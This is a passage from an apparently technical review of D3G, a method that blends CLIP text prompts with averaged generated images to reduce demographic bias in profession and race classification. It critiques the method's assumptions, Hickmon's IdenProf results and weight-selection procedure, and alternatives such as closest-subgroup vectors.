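There is good reason to keep text in the class vector. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?*, built class vectors from generated images alone. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, they reached 39.3% on ImageNet, compared with the 60.3% that Udandarao and colleagues report for text prompts with the same encoder. Images did better than text on satellite photos, with 34.7% against 26.8%. Some of the generated pictures showed the wrong thing.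 For the boxer dog breed, the language model that wrote the image prompts described a muscular man in red gloves. *D3G* adds an ethical reason to keep the text, warning that generated pictures contain stereotypes and should never be the only basis for a decision.

The formula for v_c also shows how the pictures could reduce bias. For a photo with embedding x, and leaving aside the length of v_c, by which cosine similarity also divides, the score for class c is

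x · v_c = w (x · t_c) + (1 − w) (x · m_c)

The last term is the photo's average similarity to the generated pictures of the class. Anything that all the generated pictures have in common, including their position on the image side of the gap, adds the same amount to every class's score and so cannot change which class scores highest.

The same reasoning applies to gender. If half the generated doctors and half the generated nurses are women, and CLIP's embeddings of the women in both sets have an equally strong gender signal, then apparent gender contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. A photo of a woman doctor still contains a gender signal, but the image part of the class vectors no longer shifts the result toward "nurse" because of it. The text part still does, and at w = 0.85, 85% of the original pull toward "nurse" remains. The generated pictures have to outweigh that pull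 with evidence about the job, such as the coat or the stethoscope.

Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP's picture-to-picture similarities vary more than its picture-to-text similarities. With a text weight of 0.85, the images may therefore account for more than 15% of the difference between two class scores.

SuS-X and D3G both add up similarities to a set of pictures, but D3G gives every picture the same weight. When SuS-X classifies a photo of an older female doctor, the support images most like the photo count the most. D3G instead averages the photo's similarities to all the generated doctors, including young men. Averaging is simpler and requires storing only one vector per class, but it can't give more weight to pictures that resemble the person in the photo.

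### A worked example on a circle

A two-dimensional example shows how blending moves the boundary between two classes, although real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Each embedding has length 1, so it can be described by a single angle, and a photo belongs to the class whose vector is nearest in angle. The text vector for "doctor" is at 0° and the one for "nurse" is at 90°, so the boundary is at 45°. Photos of female doctors lie at 47°, so the classifier labels them as nurses.

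Now suppose an image generator produces a male doctor at 20°, a female doctor at 47°, and two nurses at 60° and 90°. The average direction of the doctors is 33.5°. With equal weight on text and images, and with the average scaled back to length 1, the new doctor vector lies halfway between the text vector at 0° and the image average at 33.5°, at 16.75°. The nurses average 75°, so the nurse vector moves from 90° to 82.5°. The boundary is now at 49.6°, so the classifier recognises the female doctors.

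If the generated female doctor lies at 25° instead, perhaps because the image generator gave her the look of a typical male doctor, the correction falls just short:

| | Text only | Generated female doctor at 47° | Generated female doctor at 25° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor vector | 0° | 16.75° | 11.25° |
| Nurse vector | 90° | 82.5° | 82.5° |
| Boundary | 45° | 49.6° | 46.9° |
| Real female doctor at 47° | nurse | doctor | nurse |

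In the successful case, the photo's similarity to "doctor" rises from 0.68 to 0.86 and its similarity to "nurse" rises from 0.73 to 0.81. Sato and colleagues derive the general rule that a prediction changes when one class gains on another by more than the original difference between their scores. Moving the doctor vector closer to female doctors is therefore not enough if the nurse vector moves closer by a similar amount. The generated nurses reduce the correction here. If only the doctor vector had moved, the boundary would have reached 53.4°.

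The result also depends on w. *D3G* used text weights of 0.67 to 0.91 for professions, so equal weighting gives the images more influence than they had in that paper. At w = 0.85, the boundary moves only to 46.3° and the female doctors are still classified as nurses. Correcting the error requires an image weight of about 23%.

The same change can make the classifier mislabel other people. With the old boundary, it correctly labeled a male nurse whose photo lies at 48°, but with the boundary at 49.6°, it labels him a doctor.

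### The argument in four premises

*D3G* states two assumptions. One is that the image generator has learned the true range of the data better than CLIP has. The other is that CLIP can already distinguish similar classes, because otherwise blending might push a class vector in an arbitrary direction. Neither is specific enough to show that the method reduces a group disparity. For that, the argument needs four premises:

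1. With text alone, the class vector lies nearer to photos of some groups than to photos of others.
2. The image generator depicts the neglected groups faithfully, as they appear in real photos of the class.
3. CLIP's image encoder places the generated people near real people of the same group and class.
4. Averaging the pictures into the class vector helps the neglected groups more than it harms others.

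Whether an image counts as near a class depends on the competing classes. A photo of a female doctor can be fairly close to "doctor" but even closer to "nurse", as in the circle example. The group that CLIP misses also changes with the profession. In the audit by Yasser and colleagues, CLIP missed women among doctors and men among nurses. D3G gives every profession the same mix of groups, so it can be used without knowing in advance which group CLIP misses, but it can't give that group extra weight.

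A generated image can show the right demographic group but misrepresent the class. A prompt for a female doctor, for example, can produce a woman in a nurse's uniform or in a setting where real doctors seldom work. The image's embedding would then move the doctor vector toward the wrong photos. *D3G* assumes that the image generator is good enough to avoid this, and acknowledges that harmful stereotypes in the images could make the classifier less fair.

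Even a faithful picture would be of little use if CLIP's encoder reacted to signs that it was generated. Some evidence on this comes from objects and animals. In *Diversity is Definitely Needed* (2023), Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues took a network trained on real photos and fitted its final layer to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten classes such as trucks. When they plotted the network's features in two dimensions, generated and real pictures were mixed together, but the network classified 76.6% of the real pictures correctly and only 63.8% of the generated ones. The network wasn't CLIP, and the test did not compare groups of people. That comparison matters because a fault shared by all generated pictures would mostly cancel out between classes, while a fault limited to one group, such as older women, would not.

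The case for averaging in *D3G* rests partly on an analogy with bagging, a technique that trains many classifiers on random samples of the same data and combines their predictions by vote. Bagging works because the classifiers make different errors, which tend to cancel out. D3G uses one encoder and one image generator, so averaging more pictures doesn't remove a bias that either one has across all of them. More varied pictures can help a classifier that learns from each picture separately. Shipard and colleagues trained a new classifier this way and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 60% to 81% by making the generated training images more diverse, but D3G averages all the pictures of a class into one vector.

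Whether the new boundary is better depends on how many doctors and nurses it affects. On the circle, D3G corrects every doctor whose photo lies between 45° and 49.6° and misclassifies every nurse whose photo lies in the same range. It narrows the accuracy gap between male and female doctors only if a larger share of the women than of the men fall in that range. It can widen the gap between male and female nurses if the men lie closest to the boundary.

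## What the direct test found

Only one experiment has tested D3G. It measured whether the method makes CLIP more accurate overall, not whether CLIP becomes equally accurate for different groups. Hickmon ran it for the 2024 thesis, and the 2025 paper repeats the same tables. With plain prompts, accuracy at recognising professions rose from 95.14% to at most 95.87%. With prompts that named only the race, accuracy at guessing a person's race from seven categories rose from 28.20% to at most 32.33%. Neither set of prompts varied race, gender or age within a class, so these two gains provide little evidence that showing a class across demographic groups helps.

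### The photos

The test photos come from *IdenProf*, a dataset Olafenwa released in 2018. It holds 11,000 photos of chefs, doctors, engineers, farmers, firefighters, judges, mechanics, pilots, police officers and waiters, with 900 for training and 200 for testing in each profession. Its stated purpose is to train machines to recognise professionals "by their mode of dressing", so the clothes often show which profession is correct. An older type of network, trained on these photos, scored 79% on the test set. Recent models do much better without such training. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) gave the photos to various models that answer questions about pictures, and most chose the right profession about 95% of the time.

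CLIP starts at the same level, which leaves D3G few errors to correct. The dataset also has no "nurse" class, so women doctors can't be mislabeled as nurses, the mistake Yasser and colleagues found most often for them. With plain prompts and one generated picture per class, D3G missed 2 of 166 doctors. Even if both were women, the test could show very little about the best-documented gender disparity in CLIP.

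That count of 166 had to be calculated, because Hickmon gives the size of the test set as 2,000 photos, 200 per profession, but the published results fit a total of 1,234. Each accuracy figure has to be a whole number of photos divided by the size of the group. For White people, 8.92%, 18.07% and 68.19% all fit a group of 415. The same reasoning gives 355 Middle Eastern, 237 East Asian, 134 Black, 34 Southeast Asian, 33 Indian and 26 Latino people. With these group sizes, the correct answers for all the races combined give exactly the overall accuracy that Hickmon reports for each set of prompts. The separate results for the ten professions also fit a total of 1,234.

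The results are missing 766 photos. These are not a random sample, since 167 of the 200 photos of judges remain but only 61 of farmers and 51 of firefighters. This is probably because Hickmon took the race, gender and age labels from the FairFace classifier, which needs a visible face, and firefighters often wear helmets and masks.

The labels also conflict with the dataset's own description, which, according to Hickmon, lists 91.1% of the people as White. FairFace labelled only 34% of the 1,234 people as White. Definitions could explain some of the difference, because the US census has traditionally counted Middle Eastern people as White, but they can't explain all of it. If the 91.1% figure holds for the test photos, at most 178 of the 2,000 show someone who isn't White, yet FairFace labelled 438 people as Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian. Either the description is wrong or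 many of the labels are, and the race results depend on those labels.

### Professions

The table gives accuracy on the ten professions for each set of prompts. The number in brackets is how many of the 1,234 photos were classified correctly, again calculated from the percentages.

| Prompts name the profession and | CLIP, text only | D3G, one picture per prompt | D3G, five pictures per prompt | Photos gained from text only to five pictures |
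|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 95.14% (1,174) | 95.54% (1,179) | 95.87% (1,183) | 9 |
| gender | 96.52% (1,191) | 96.52% (1,191) | 96.76% (1,194) | 3 |
| one of four races | 95.22% (1,175) | 95.30% (1,176) | 95.38% (1,177) | 2 |
| one of seven races | 94.73% (1,169) | 95.22% (1,175) | 95.62% (1,180) | 11 |
| age | 94.81% (1,170) | 95.06% (1,173) | 95.54% (1,179) | 9 |

With pictures generated from plain prompts, the classifier labels nine more photos correctly. Those prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", don't mention a demographic group, so the gain shows at most that generated pictures of a profession help a little. If demographic variety helped, pictures made from demographic prompts should have done better than the plain ones, and mostly they didn't. With seven races and five pictures per prompt, D3G uses 350 pictures, compared with 50 for plain prompts, and classifies three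 fewer photos correctly.

Gender is the exception, but most of the gain came from the words rather than the pictures. The text-only column uses the same wording without any pictures, and there adding "male" and "female" raised the number of correct photos from 1,174 to 1,191, a gain of 17. Pictures added at most 11 for any set of prompts, and only 3 on top of the gender words. Adding the two words without any pictures beats every version of D3G that uses other prompts. Hickmon doesn't explain why gender words help. Averaging several phrasings can't be the whole reason, because the three sets of race and age words also supply several phrasings, and two of them lowered accuracy.

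Hickmon acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the gains could come from either the profession words in the prompt or the pictures, and that finding out which would take more tests. The text-only results already partly separate the two, because the wording is the same within each row. But they can't show whether varied pictures are better than the same number of unvaried ones. Testing that would mean comparing, say, ten plain pictures of each profession with five of men and five of women, using the same text.

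A net gain of nine photos can also be the result of larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. When Hickmon went from one plain picture per profession to five, D3G recognised 10 more waiters, 1 more engineer and 1 more farmer, but 3 fewer chefs, 3 fewer judges and 2 fewer mechanics. The net gain was four photos, but at least 20 changed between right and wrong. The text weight also changed, from 0.85 to 0.71, so the extra pictures may not account for all of the difference.

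The reliability of the nine-photo gain depends on how many new errors D3G made. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same photos, considers only the photos that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If D3G corrected nine of CLIP's errors and made no new ones, chance would produce a difference that large about 0.4% of the time. If it corrected 15 and made 6 new ones, chance would do so about 8% of the time, and most researchers would not consider the difference reliable. Hickmon publishes only totals, so either could be true.

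### Race

In the second task, CLIP classifies people by race as White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Middle Eastern. FairFace's labels count as the correct answers, so a good score means only that CLIP's labels match FairFace's.

| Prompts name the race and | CLIP, text only | D3G, one picture per prompt | D3G, five pictures per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else ("a photo of a Black person") | 28.20% (348) | 31.85% (393) | 32.33% (399) |
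| gender | 28.61% (353) | 32.90% (406) | 33.55% (414) |
| age | 25.69% (317) | 30.96% (382) | 32.25% (398) |
| profession | 44.65% (551) | 45.38% (560) | 45.46% (561) |

These gains are larger, between 51 and 81 photos in the first three rows with five pictures, and are unlikely to be due to chance. But the age prompts, which gained the most, had the lowest text-only accuracy, and even with the pictures they classified one fewer photo correctly than the prompts that name only race. Much of their gain made up for wording that had hurt CLIP.

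Accuracy is low in absolute terms. Hickmon compares it with random guessing among seven races, which would be right about 14% of the time. A tougher comparison is a classifier that labels every photo "White". It would get 415 photos right, or 33.6%, one photo more than the best D3G result without profession prompts. This comparison is slightly unfair to D3G, because the constant classifier gets everyone else wrong. If every race counted equally, it would score 14.3%, while D3G with race prompts and one picture would score 34.5%. D3G's predictions therefore contain some information about race that a constant label doesn't, but top-1 accuracy can't show this when group sizes are so uneven.

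The results for each race vary enormously:

| FairFace label | Photos | Race prompts, one picture | Race prompts, five pictures | Profession prompts, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 415 | 8.92% (37) | 9.40% (39) | 68.19% (283) |
| Middle Eastern | 355 | 32.68% (116) | 26.48% (94) | 13.80% (49) |
| East Asian | 237 | 52.74% (125) | 66.24% (157) | 43.46% (103) |
| Black | 134 | 66.42% (89) | 61.94% (83) | 70.90% (95) |
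| Southeast Asian | 34 | 8.82% (3) | 5.88% (2) | 20.59% (7) |
| Indian | 33 | 60.61% (20) | 60.61% (20) | 57.58% (19) |
| Latino | 26 | 11.54% (3) | 15.38% (4) | 15.38% (4) |

With race prompts and one picture, D3G's labels matched FairFace's for 66% of Black people and 9% of White people, the largest group in the test. Hickmon found this surprising and suggested that diverse pictures can move a class vector away from where it should be. That may be right, but the tables don't support it directly because they don't give text-only accuracy for each race. CLIP may have been just as bad at identifying White people without the added picture. Diversity also seems an unlikely cause here, since each race had only one prompt, such as "a photo of a white person", and one generated picture.

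With five pictures instead of one, D3G classified only six more photos correctly overall. It got 32 more East Asian people right, but 22 fewer Middle Eastern people and 6 fewer Black people. Profession prompts, such as "a photo of a white doctor", look so much better overall because of a similar trade-off. They produce 246 more correct classifications of White people than race prompts do, but 67 fewer of Middle Eastern people and 22 fewer of East Asian people. Overall accuracy rises by more than 13 points, while accuracy on Middle Eastern people falls from 33% to 14%.

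Some of Hickmon's explanations rest on very few photos. One is that age prompts help most for Indian people, where they gave 23 correct classifications and race prompts gave 20. Another is that gender prompts help most for Black and Middle Eastern people, perhaps because the training data show too few people of one gender in those groups. For Black people, gender prompts gave three more correct classifications than profession prompts with one picture per prompt, but four fewer with five pictures.

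Hickmon concludes from the low scores that CLIP lacks a deep understanding of race, but wrong labels may also have lowered the scores. If FairFace labeled some White people Middle Eastern, as the conflict with the dataset's description suggests, CLIP was marked wrong whenever it answered "White" for them. The choice of categories matters too. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* gave a CLIP model only four races to choose from, and the model named the right one for 95.3% of generated faces. Generated faces may be easier to label, but the two missing categories, Middle Eastern and Latino, make up 31% of Hickmon's test.

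### Choosing the weight on the test photos

Every number for D3G in the first two tables is the best result from the 101 text weights that Hickmon scanned. These are the weights that won:

| Added to the prompts | Professions, one picture | Professions, five pictures | Race, one picture | Race, five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
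| Four races | 0.90 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Seven races | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Age | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Profession | – | – | 0.90 | 0.92 |

This procedure has two flaws as a test. Hickmon describes no separate set of photos for choosing the weight, and so seems to have chosen it using the same photos as the final score, although *IdenProf* has 9,000 labelled training photos that could have been used instead. Also, a weight of 1 removes the pictures and restores ordinary CLIP, so the best of the 101 results can never be worse than CLIP. In the profession table, D3G ties with CLIP once and beats it nine times, but useless pictures could also have produced a table with no losses.

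Hickmon's results for MuSE, the earlier method that D3G extends, show how scanning for the best weight can hide a loss. On a set of satellite photos, with text averaged from many descriptions, CLIP alone and MuSE with the best weight both scored 71.45%, but MuSE with a fixed weight scored 71.06%. The descriptions typically had aeroplanes in flight, whereas the aeroplanes in the real photos were on the ground, so the generated pictures could match their prompts perfectly and still be poor examples of the class.

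It is harder to say how much the scan inflates D3G's results. The evidence comes from a related problem, in which the user has a few real, labelled photos of each class and blends their average with the text. Li, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), using ten datasets, five models and up to 16 photos per class. They ran the same kind of scan, using the test labels to compare 101 weights, but treated the result as an upper limit that no real user could count on reaching.

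To choose a weight, Li and colleagues used a leave-one-out procedure. It removes one labelled photo from its class average, checks whether the blended vectors still classify that photo correctly, and repeats this for every photo. They then chose the weight that gave the most correct answers. On average, its accuracy was within 0.9 percentage points of the upper limit. A loss of 0.9 points is tolerable in most uses, but D3G's gains on professions are all smaller, from 0.16 to 0.89 points with five pictures. A similar loss could cancel them, while the race gains of 4 to 7 points would mostly remain. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues worked with real photos and mostly with classes such as pets, cars and textures.

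D3G could use the procedure too, since the prompt gives the class of every generated picture. Where a class has at least two pictures, a user could choose the weight by leaving each one out in turn, without any labelled photos. But if generated pictures resemble one another more than they resemble photographs, the procedure would put too much weight on them.

A better weight may not help much. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, small classifiers fitted to the embeddings of the same labelled photos. Two of these beat the blend by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average, even when the blend's weight was chosen as the best one using the test labels. Blending can only move each class vector along the line between its text and its average picture, whereas a probe can move it in any direction, including away from a feature that leads the classifier to confuse two classes.

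Hickmon also takes the weights as evidence that diversity matters when classifying demographics, because the pictures got about 30% of the weight in most of the race tests. But the prompts that name only race got the same 30%, and they add no variation in gender or age.

### Accuracy by group

Hickmon doesn't report profession accuracy separately for women and men, or for each race, before and after adding the pictures, so we can't tell whether D3G reduces a group disparity. Hickmon could have calculated these accuracies without new pictures or labels by sorting CLIP's and D3G's answers by group, using the FairFace gender, race and age labels already available for each person.

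The overall accuracy figures don't show how large the gap between men and women was, or whether D3G narrowed or widened it. If women make up 19.4% of the 1,234 photos, as they do of the whole dataset, there are about 239 of them. CLIP made 60 errors with plain prompts. If all 60 were on women, the accuracy gap would be 25 points, and if they were spread in proportion to each group's share of the photos, there would be no gap. D3G classified nine more photos correctly. If it corrected nine errors on women and changed nothing else, women's accuracy would rise by 3.8 points. If all nine were on men, men's accuracy would rise by 0.9 points and women's would not change. Overall accuracy would be 95.87% in both cases.

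Hickmon does show that generated pictures can correct a one-sided error, but for objects. ImageNet has separate classes for "mushroom" and "agaric", a type of mushroom, and CLIP strongly favoured the second. It recognised 10% of the mushrooms and all of the agarics. With generated pictures, MuSE recognised 56% of the mushrooms and 90% of the agarics, a large improvement for one class with a modest loss of accuracy on the other. D3G would need to make the same kind of correction for male and female nurses. But Hickmon looked for pairs of classes that CLIP confused especially often, so the size of the improvement isn't typical. On another pair, frilled lizards and agamas, MuSE raised accuracy on agamas from 78% to 84% and lowered it on frilled lizards from 100% to 94%. Moving a boundary between two classes is also simpler than helping one group within a class without harming another.

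Hickmon acknowledges much of this, writing that D3G "does not remove demographic biases, but rather, it offsets learned biases". Hickmon also says that averaging over equal numbers of pictures isn't neutral, because CLIP doesn't treat the groups in them equally, and suggests giving more weight to the groups that CLIP rarely chooses. The planned next steps include measuring the balance between groups, checking whether CLIP's race results are statistically significant, and testing on all 11,000 *IdenProf* photos and on the FairFace photos. Hickmon also wanted to repeat the work with a CLIP model whose training data are public. OpenAI has not released the training data for the model used in the experiment, so nobody can confirm that imbalance in those data caused the errors.

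The 2025 paper lists the same steps as future work, and no one appears to have published a replication or direct follow-up as of early December 2026. The closest study is by Shi and colleagues, who also represented classes with generated pictures but did not vary the demographic group of the people in them. FACET would be a more demanding test than *IdenProf* because it includes nurses and CLIP's gaps on it are large enough for a correction to narrow.

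## What averaging does to people who look atypical for a class

D3G averages pictures of many groups into one vector per class, on the assumption that this vector suits all of them. The classifier compares each photo only with that average, which may be close to none of the groups within a profession if they lie far apart in CLIP's embedding space.

### Averages and flat boundaries

With one vector per class, all of the same length, a photo with embedding x goes to class i ahead of class j when

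x · (cᵢ − cⱼ) > 0

The boundary is where this expression is zero. Its points all lie at right angles to a fixed direction, cᵢ − cⱼ, so the boundary is flat. Moving a class vector tilts the boundary but can't bend it around a small cluster of unusual photos.

A badly placed average is a different problem from a flat boundary. On the circle from the earlier example, suppose doctors form two clusters, at 0° and 100°, and nurses lie at 130°. The doctors' average is at 50°, so doctors at 100° are 50° from their own class vector but only 30° from the nurses', and the classifier labels them as nurses. Moving the doctors' vector to 90° would classify everyone correctly. If the nurses were at 50° instead, between the two clusters of doctors, the flat boundary would be the problem, and no single vector per class would work. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it much easier for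 a flat boundary to separate the classes, so poor placement is probably the more common problem.

How far an average lies from its members depends on how much they differ. If n vectors of length 1 all have similarity s to one another, their average has this similarity to each:

√[(1 + (n − 1)s) / n]

For seven groups, that gives 0.96 when s is 0.9 and 0.76 when s is 0.5. For gender, CLIP's text vectors are similar enough that averaging them does little harm. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.971 to "male firefighter", 0.919 to "female firefighter" and 0.959 to the average of the two. Those figures imply that the average has a similarity of about 0.985 to both the male and female vectors. *D3G* doesn't report how far apart its generated groups are.

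### The Arctic fox

The fullest study of this problem, *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024), concerns objects and animals. It measured how widely the image embeddings of each ImageNet class spread around their mean, and compared that spread with accuracy. It used CLIP and two models trained in other ways, each with one vector per class. More varied classes had lower accuracy in every comparison, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.72. The weakest correlation was for CLIP when spread was measured with its own embeddings, where spread accounts for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy. These correlations don't prove that variety causes the errors, since varied classes might also have more lookalikes.

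The problem is clearer in single classes. CLIP recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes, whose white coats make them look more like a typical wolf than a typical fox. It recognised 97.3% of typical pears but 30.3% of puréed pears.

CLIP can often recognise unusual members of a class when given a more specific text prompt. Adding "molten" to "cake" improved average precision on molten cakes by more than 40 points. Moayeri and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, still with one vector per class, on CLIP's embeddings of foxes. The text vector for "fox" was about as biased as a classifier trained on fox photos when only 3% of them showed Arctic foxes. This is some support for D3G, because it suggests that a better mix of examples can improve even a single vector. But D3G can only average, so it can't place that vector as freely as training can.

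### Scoring by the closest vectors

Moayeri and colleagues instead keep the subgroups apart. A language model lists kinds and states of each class, likely backgrounds and nearby objects, and general attributes such as region and income level. CLIP turns each entry into a text vector, which gives hundreds of vectors per class. The score for a class is the photo's average similarity to the k closest of them:

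score(c) = (1/k) Σ x · v, summed over the k vectors v of class c most similar to x

When only the 16 closest description vectors count (k = 16), a photo of an Arctic fox needs to resemble only a few descriptions, such as "arctic fox" and "white fox", and its distance from the rest no longer lowers its score. The closest vectors differ from photo to photo, so the boundary between classes can bend.

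The method was tested on Dollar Street, a set of photos of household objects from homes at different income levels, and on GeoDE, which shows objects from different world regions. The table gives a CLIP model's accuracy, in per cent, with this method and with two averaging methods. One of those uses only class names, and the other adds random words or characters to them.

| Method | Dollar Street, overall | Dollar Street, worst income group | Dollar Street, worst region | GeoDE, overall | GeoDE, worst region |
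|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, averaged | 51.51 | 34.76 | 42.43 | 90.15 | 86.63 |
| Random words added, averaged | 51.37 | 34.97 | 42.71 | 91.59 | 89.06 |
| 16 closest subgroup vectors | 52.70 | 37.21 | 44.04 | 91.75 | 89.12 |

On Dollar Street, accuracy rose 2.5 points for the worst-scoring income group and 1.2 points overall, so the gap between them narrowed from 16.8 points to 15.5. On GeoDE, random words produced nearly the whole gain. With BLIP-2, another image-text model, random words did slightly better than subgroup vectors for the worst-scoring income group on Dollar Street (33.1% against 32.8%). The evidence that separate vectors help disadvantaged groups therefore comes mostly from one dataset and one model.

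Better models haven't closed the income gap either. *SigLIP 2* still shows differences of 28 to 33 points between income groups on Dollar Street, and *STAMP* (2026) found that stronger models gained more accuracy on photos from richer homes than on photos from poorer homes.

If k includes every vector, the method is plain averaging. As Moayeri and colleagues lowered k, overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst 5% of classes both rose at first. Below a certain point, overall accuracy fell while accuracy on the worst classes kept rising. A small k helps the classifier recognize an unusual fox that resembles only one description, but it also means that one misleading description from another class can determine the result.

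Their analysis has a further consequence for D3G. Averaging the vectors before the comparison is not quite the same as averaging the similarities:

cos(x, v̄) = (average of x · vᵢ) / ‖v̄‖

The more the vectors differ, the shorter their average v̄ is, and dividing by a smaller length raises the score. Suppose a photo has an average similarity of 0.60 to the pictures of each of two professions, and the professions' average vectors have lengths 0.8 and 0.9. The scores are 0.75 and 0.67, so the profession with the more varied pictures gets the higher score. In the tests on objects, averaging the vectors first helped the worst classes but usually lowered overall accuracy. D3G also averages embeddings, so it tends to raise the scores of professions whose generated pictures vary a lot, whether or not CLIP is less accurate for some of the people in them.

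### One "doctor" vector or several

For people, the best case for averaging comes from work on text. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that CLIP's vector for a phrase that combines two ideas is often close to a sum of one part for each. Applied to a doctor, this means

v(female doctor) ≈ base + doctor + female

The group parts are defined to add up to zero, so averaging over the groups leaves only the base and "doctor". Trager and colleagues tried this on celebrity portraits, using the same version of CLIP as D3G to sort people by blond or dark hair. Averaging the prompts for men and women raised accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 72.8% to 83.9%, but lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 85.5%.

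If each embedding were exactly the sum of a gender part and a profession part, using separate vectors for men and women would not change which profession scored highest. For a photo of a woman, switching from "male doctor" to "female doctor" would raise the score by as much as switching from "male nurse" to "female nurse". Separate vectors can help only where the embedding differs from that sum, for example if scrubs shift it toward "nurse" more for a woman than for a man.

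An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, tested separate text vectors on the same hair-colour task. Their method estimates how likely each group a is for the photo, compares the classes within each group, and combines the results:

P(class | photo) = Σₐ P(class | photo, a) P(a | photo)

With the CLIP version that D3G uses, separating vectors by gender alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.4% to 74.3%. Separating them by gender, age and race raised it to 80.8% but lowered average accuracy from 87.0% to 83.0%. With a smaller CLIP model, vectors that named gender and age raised worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 85.0% and average accuracy from 81.1% to 87.7%. The two studies used different prompts, so their starting accuracies differed, but their results don't suggest that separate vectors generally work better than an average for people.

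Generated pictures of professions could behave differently from text about hair colour, though. The next table uses invented similarities between two photos and four generated pictures to show how separate vectors could fix one error and cause another.

| Photo | Male doctor | Female doctor | Male nurse | Female nurse | Choice by average | Choice by closest picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
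| Female doctor | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | nurse (0.74 to 0.73) | doctor (0.80 to 0.78) |
| Male nurse | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | nurse (0.77 to 0.75) | doctor (0.80 to 0.78) |

The female doctor benefits because her low similarity to the picture of the male doctor no longer counts against her. The male nurse does worse because that picture resembles him, perhaps only in that both show men. Comparing professions within each group, as An and colleagues do, wouldn't help him, since the picture of the male doctor would still score higher than the picture of the male nurse. But it would prevent errors that arise when one class lacks a vector for a group that another class has. For example, if only the doctors had an "older" vector, an older nurse could match it on age.

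Naming a group also affects some groups more than others. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's scores for "a photo of a person" with its scores for prompts that named the person's race. The neutral prompt scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three datasets, but the race-specific prompt generally scored higher for Black and Asian faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes Wolfe and Caliskan's similar finding that CLIP tends to apply the plain label "person" to white and male faces. A vector for "Black doctor" might therefore match photos of Black people partly because of the word "Black". That does little harm if every profession has such a vector and the word raises each one's score equally.

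In standard D3G, separate vectors for each group would also each depend on a single picture. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), which uses averages of 16 real photos per class to detect unreliable predictions, argues that averaging limits the effect of one odd photo. It also recommends several vectors when a class has distinct visual subgroups. With seven race vectors per class, k can't be 16, and k = 7 just gives the average. Smaller values would keep the groups separate but give each odd picture more influence.

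Nobody appears to have tested a separate vector for each demographic group, made from generated faces. D3G averages all the generated pictures of a class, and so do Shi and colleagues. A direct test would use the same generated pictures to classify FACET photos in three ways, by the average of all the pictures, by the closest picture and by the separate group vectors, then report accuracy for women and men in each occupation.

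### How much weight each group should get

*D3G* suggests two rules for giving the groups unequal weights, but the rules can conflict. One gives more weight to groups that are scarce in the dataset, and the other to groups that CLIP rarely chooses. In Hickmon's test, White people were the largest group by FairFace's labels, but with most prompts they were among the least often recognised, so the first rule would lower their weight and the second would raise it.

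*D3G* also mentions using the demographics of the training data to set the weights. If the weights were inversely proportional to the gender shares that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M, men would get about 45% and women about 55%. Applying these weights to every profession would give extra weight to female nurses, whom CLIP already recognises more often than male nurses.

The effect of the weights depends on whether they differ between professions. Suppose gender adds the same amount to a picture's embedding in every profession. Let π be the women's share of the weight in a class, and let G be how much more similar a photo of a woman is to the female pictures than to the male ones. Gender then shifts the image part of her score toward "nurse" by

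(1 − w)(π_nurse − π_doctor) G

If every profession has the same proportions, the shift is zero, so equal shares and population shares lead to the same decisions. Workforce shares differ between professions, so using them brings the shift back. If women made up 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors, half of G, scaled by the image weight, would pull photos of women doctors toward "nurse". That could raise overall accuracy on photos that reflect the workforce, but it would lead to more errors on the people CLIP already misclassifies.

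To offset the stereotype in the text, the generated pictures would need to show more women among the doctors than among the nurses. Even if every generated doctor were a woman and every generated nurse a man, the pictures could cancel a text bias of at most 0.18 G at w = 0.85.

Researchers studying image generators have proposed several fairness targets but haven't agreed on one. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish equal representation, proportions that match workforce or census statistics, and equal performance for every group. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the proportions and don't claim that any choice is correct. Their example target for doctors is 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. They round each group's share to whole pictures, so a set of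 five would contain three White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from another group and no Black doctors. D3G could avoid this by generating the same number of pictures for each group and weighting the groups by their target proportions.

The case for matching the population or the workforce is strongest when people will see the pictures, because pictures can change beliefs about who does a job. D3G uses its pictures only to improve a classifier, so equal accuracy across groups is a more relevant target. The right weights are then those that bring the groups' accuracies closest together without lowering them, and finding them requires real photos labelled by profession and group. *BendVLM* (2024) also avoids choosing proportions, by using reference images with group labels to adjust a text vector until it is equally distant from the relevant pictures of men and women. But making the "doctor"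 vector equally distant from pictures of male and female doctors doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because the pictures of women may be closer to the vector for "nurse".

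## How representative the generated people are

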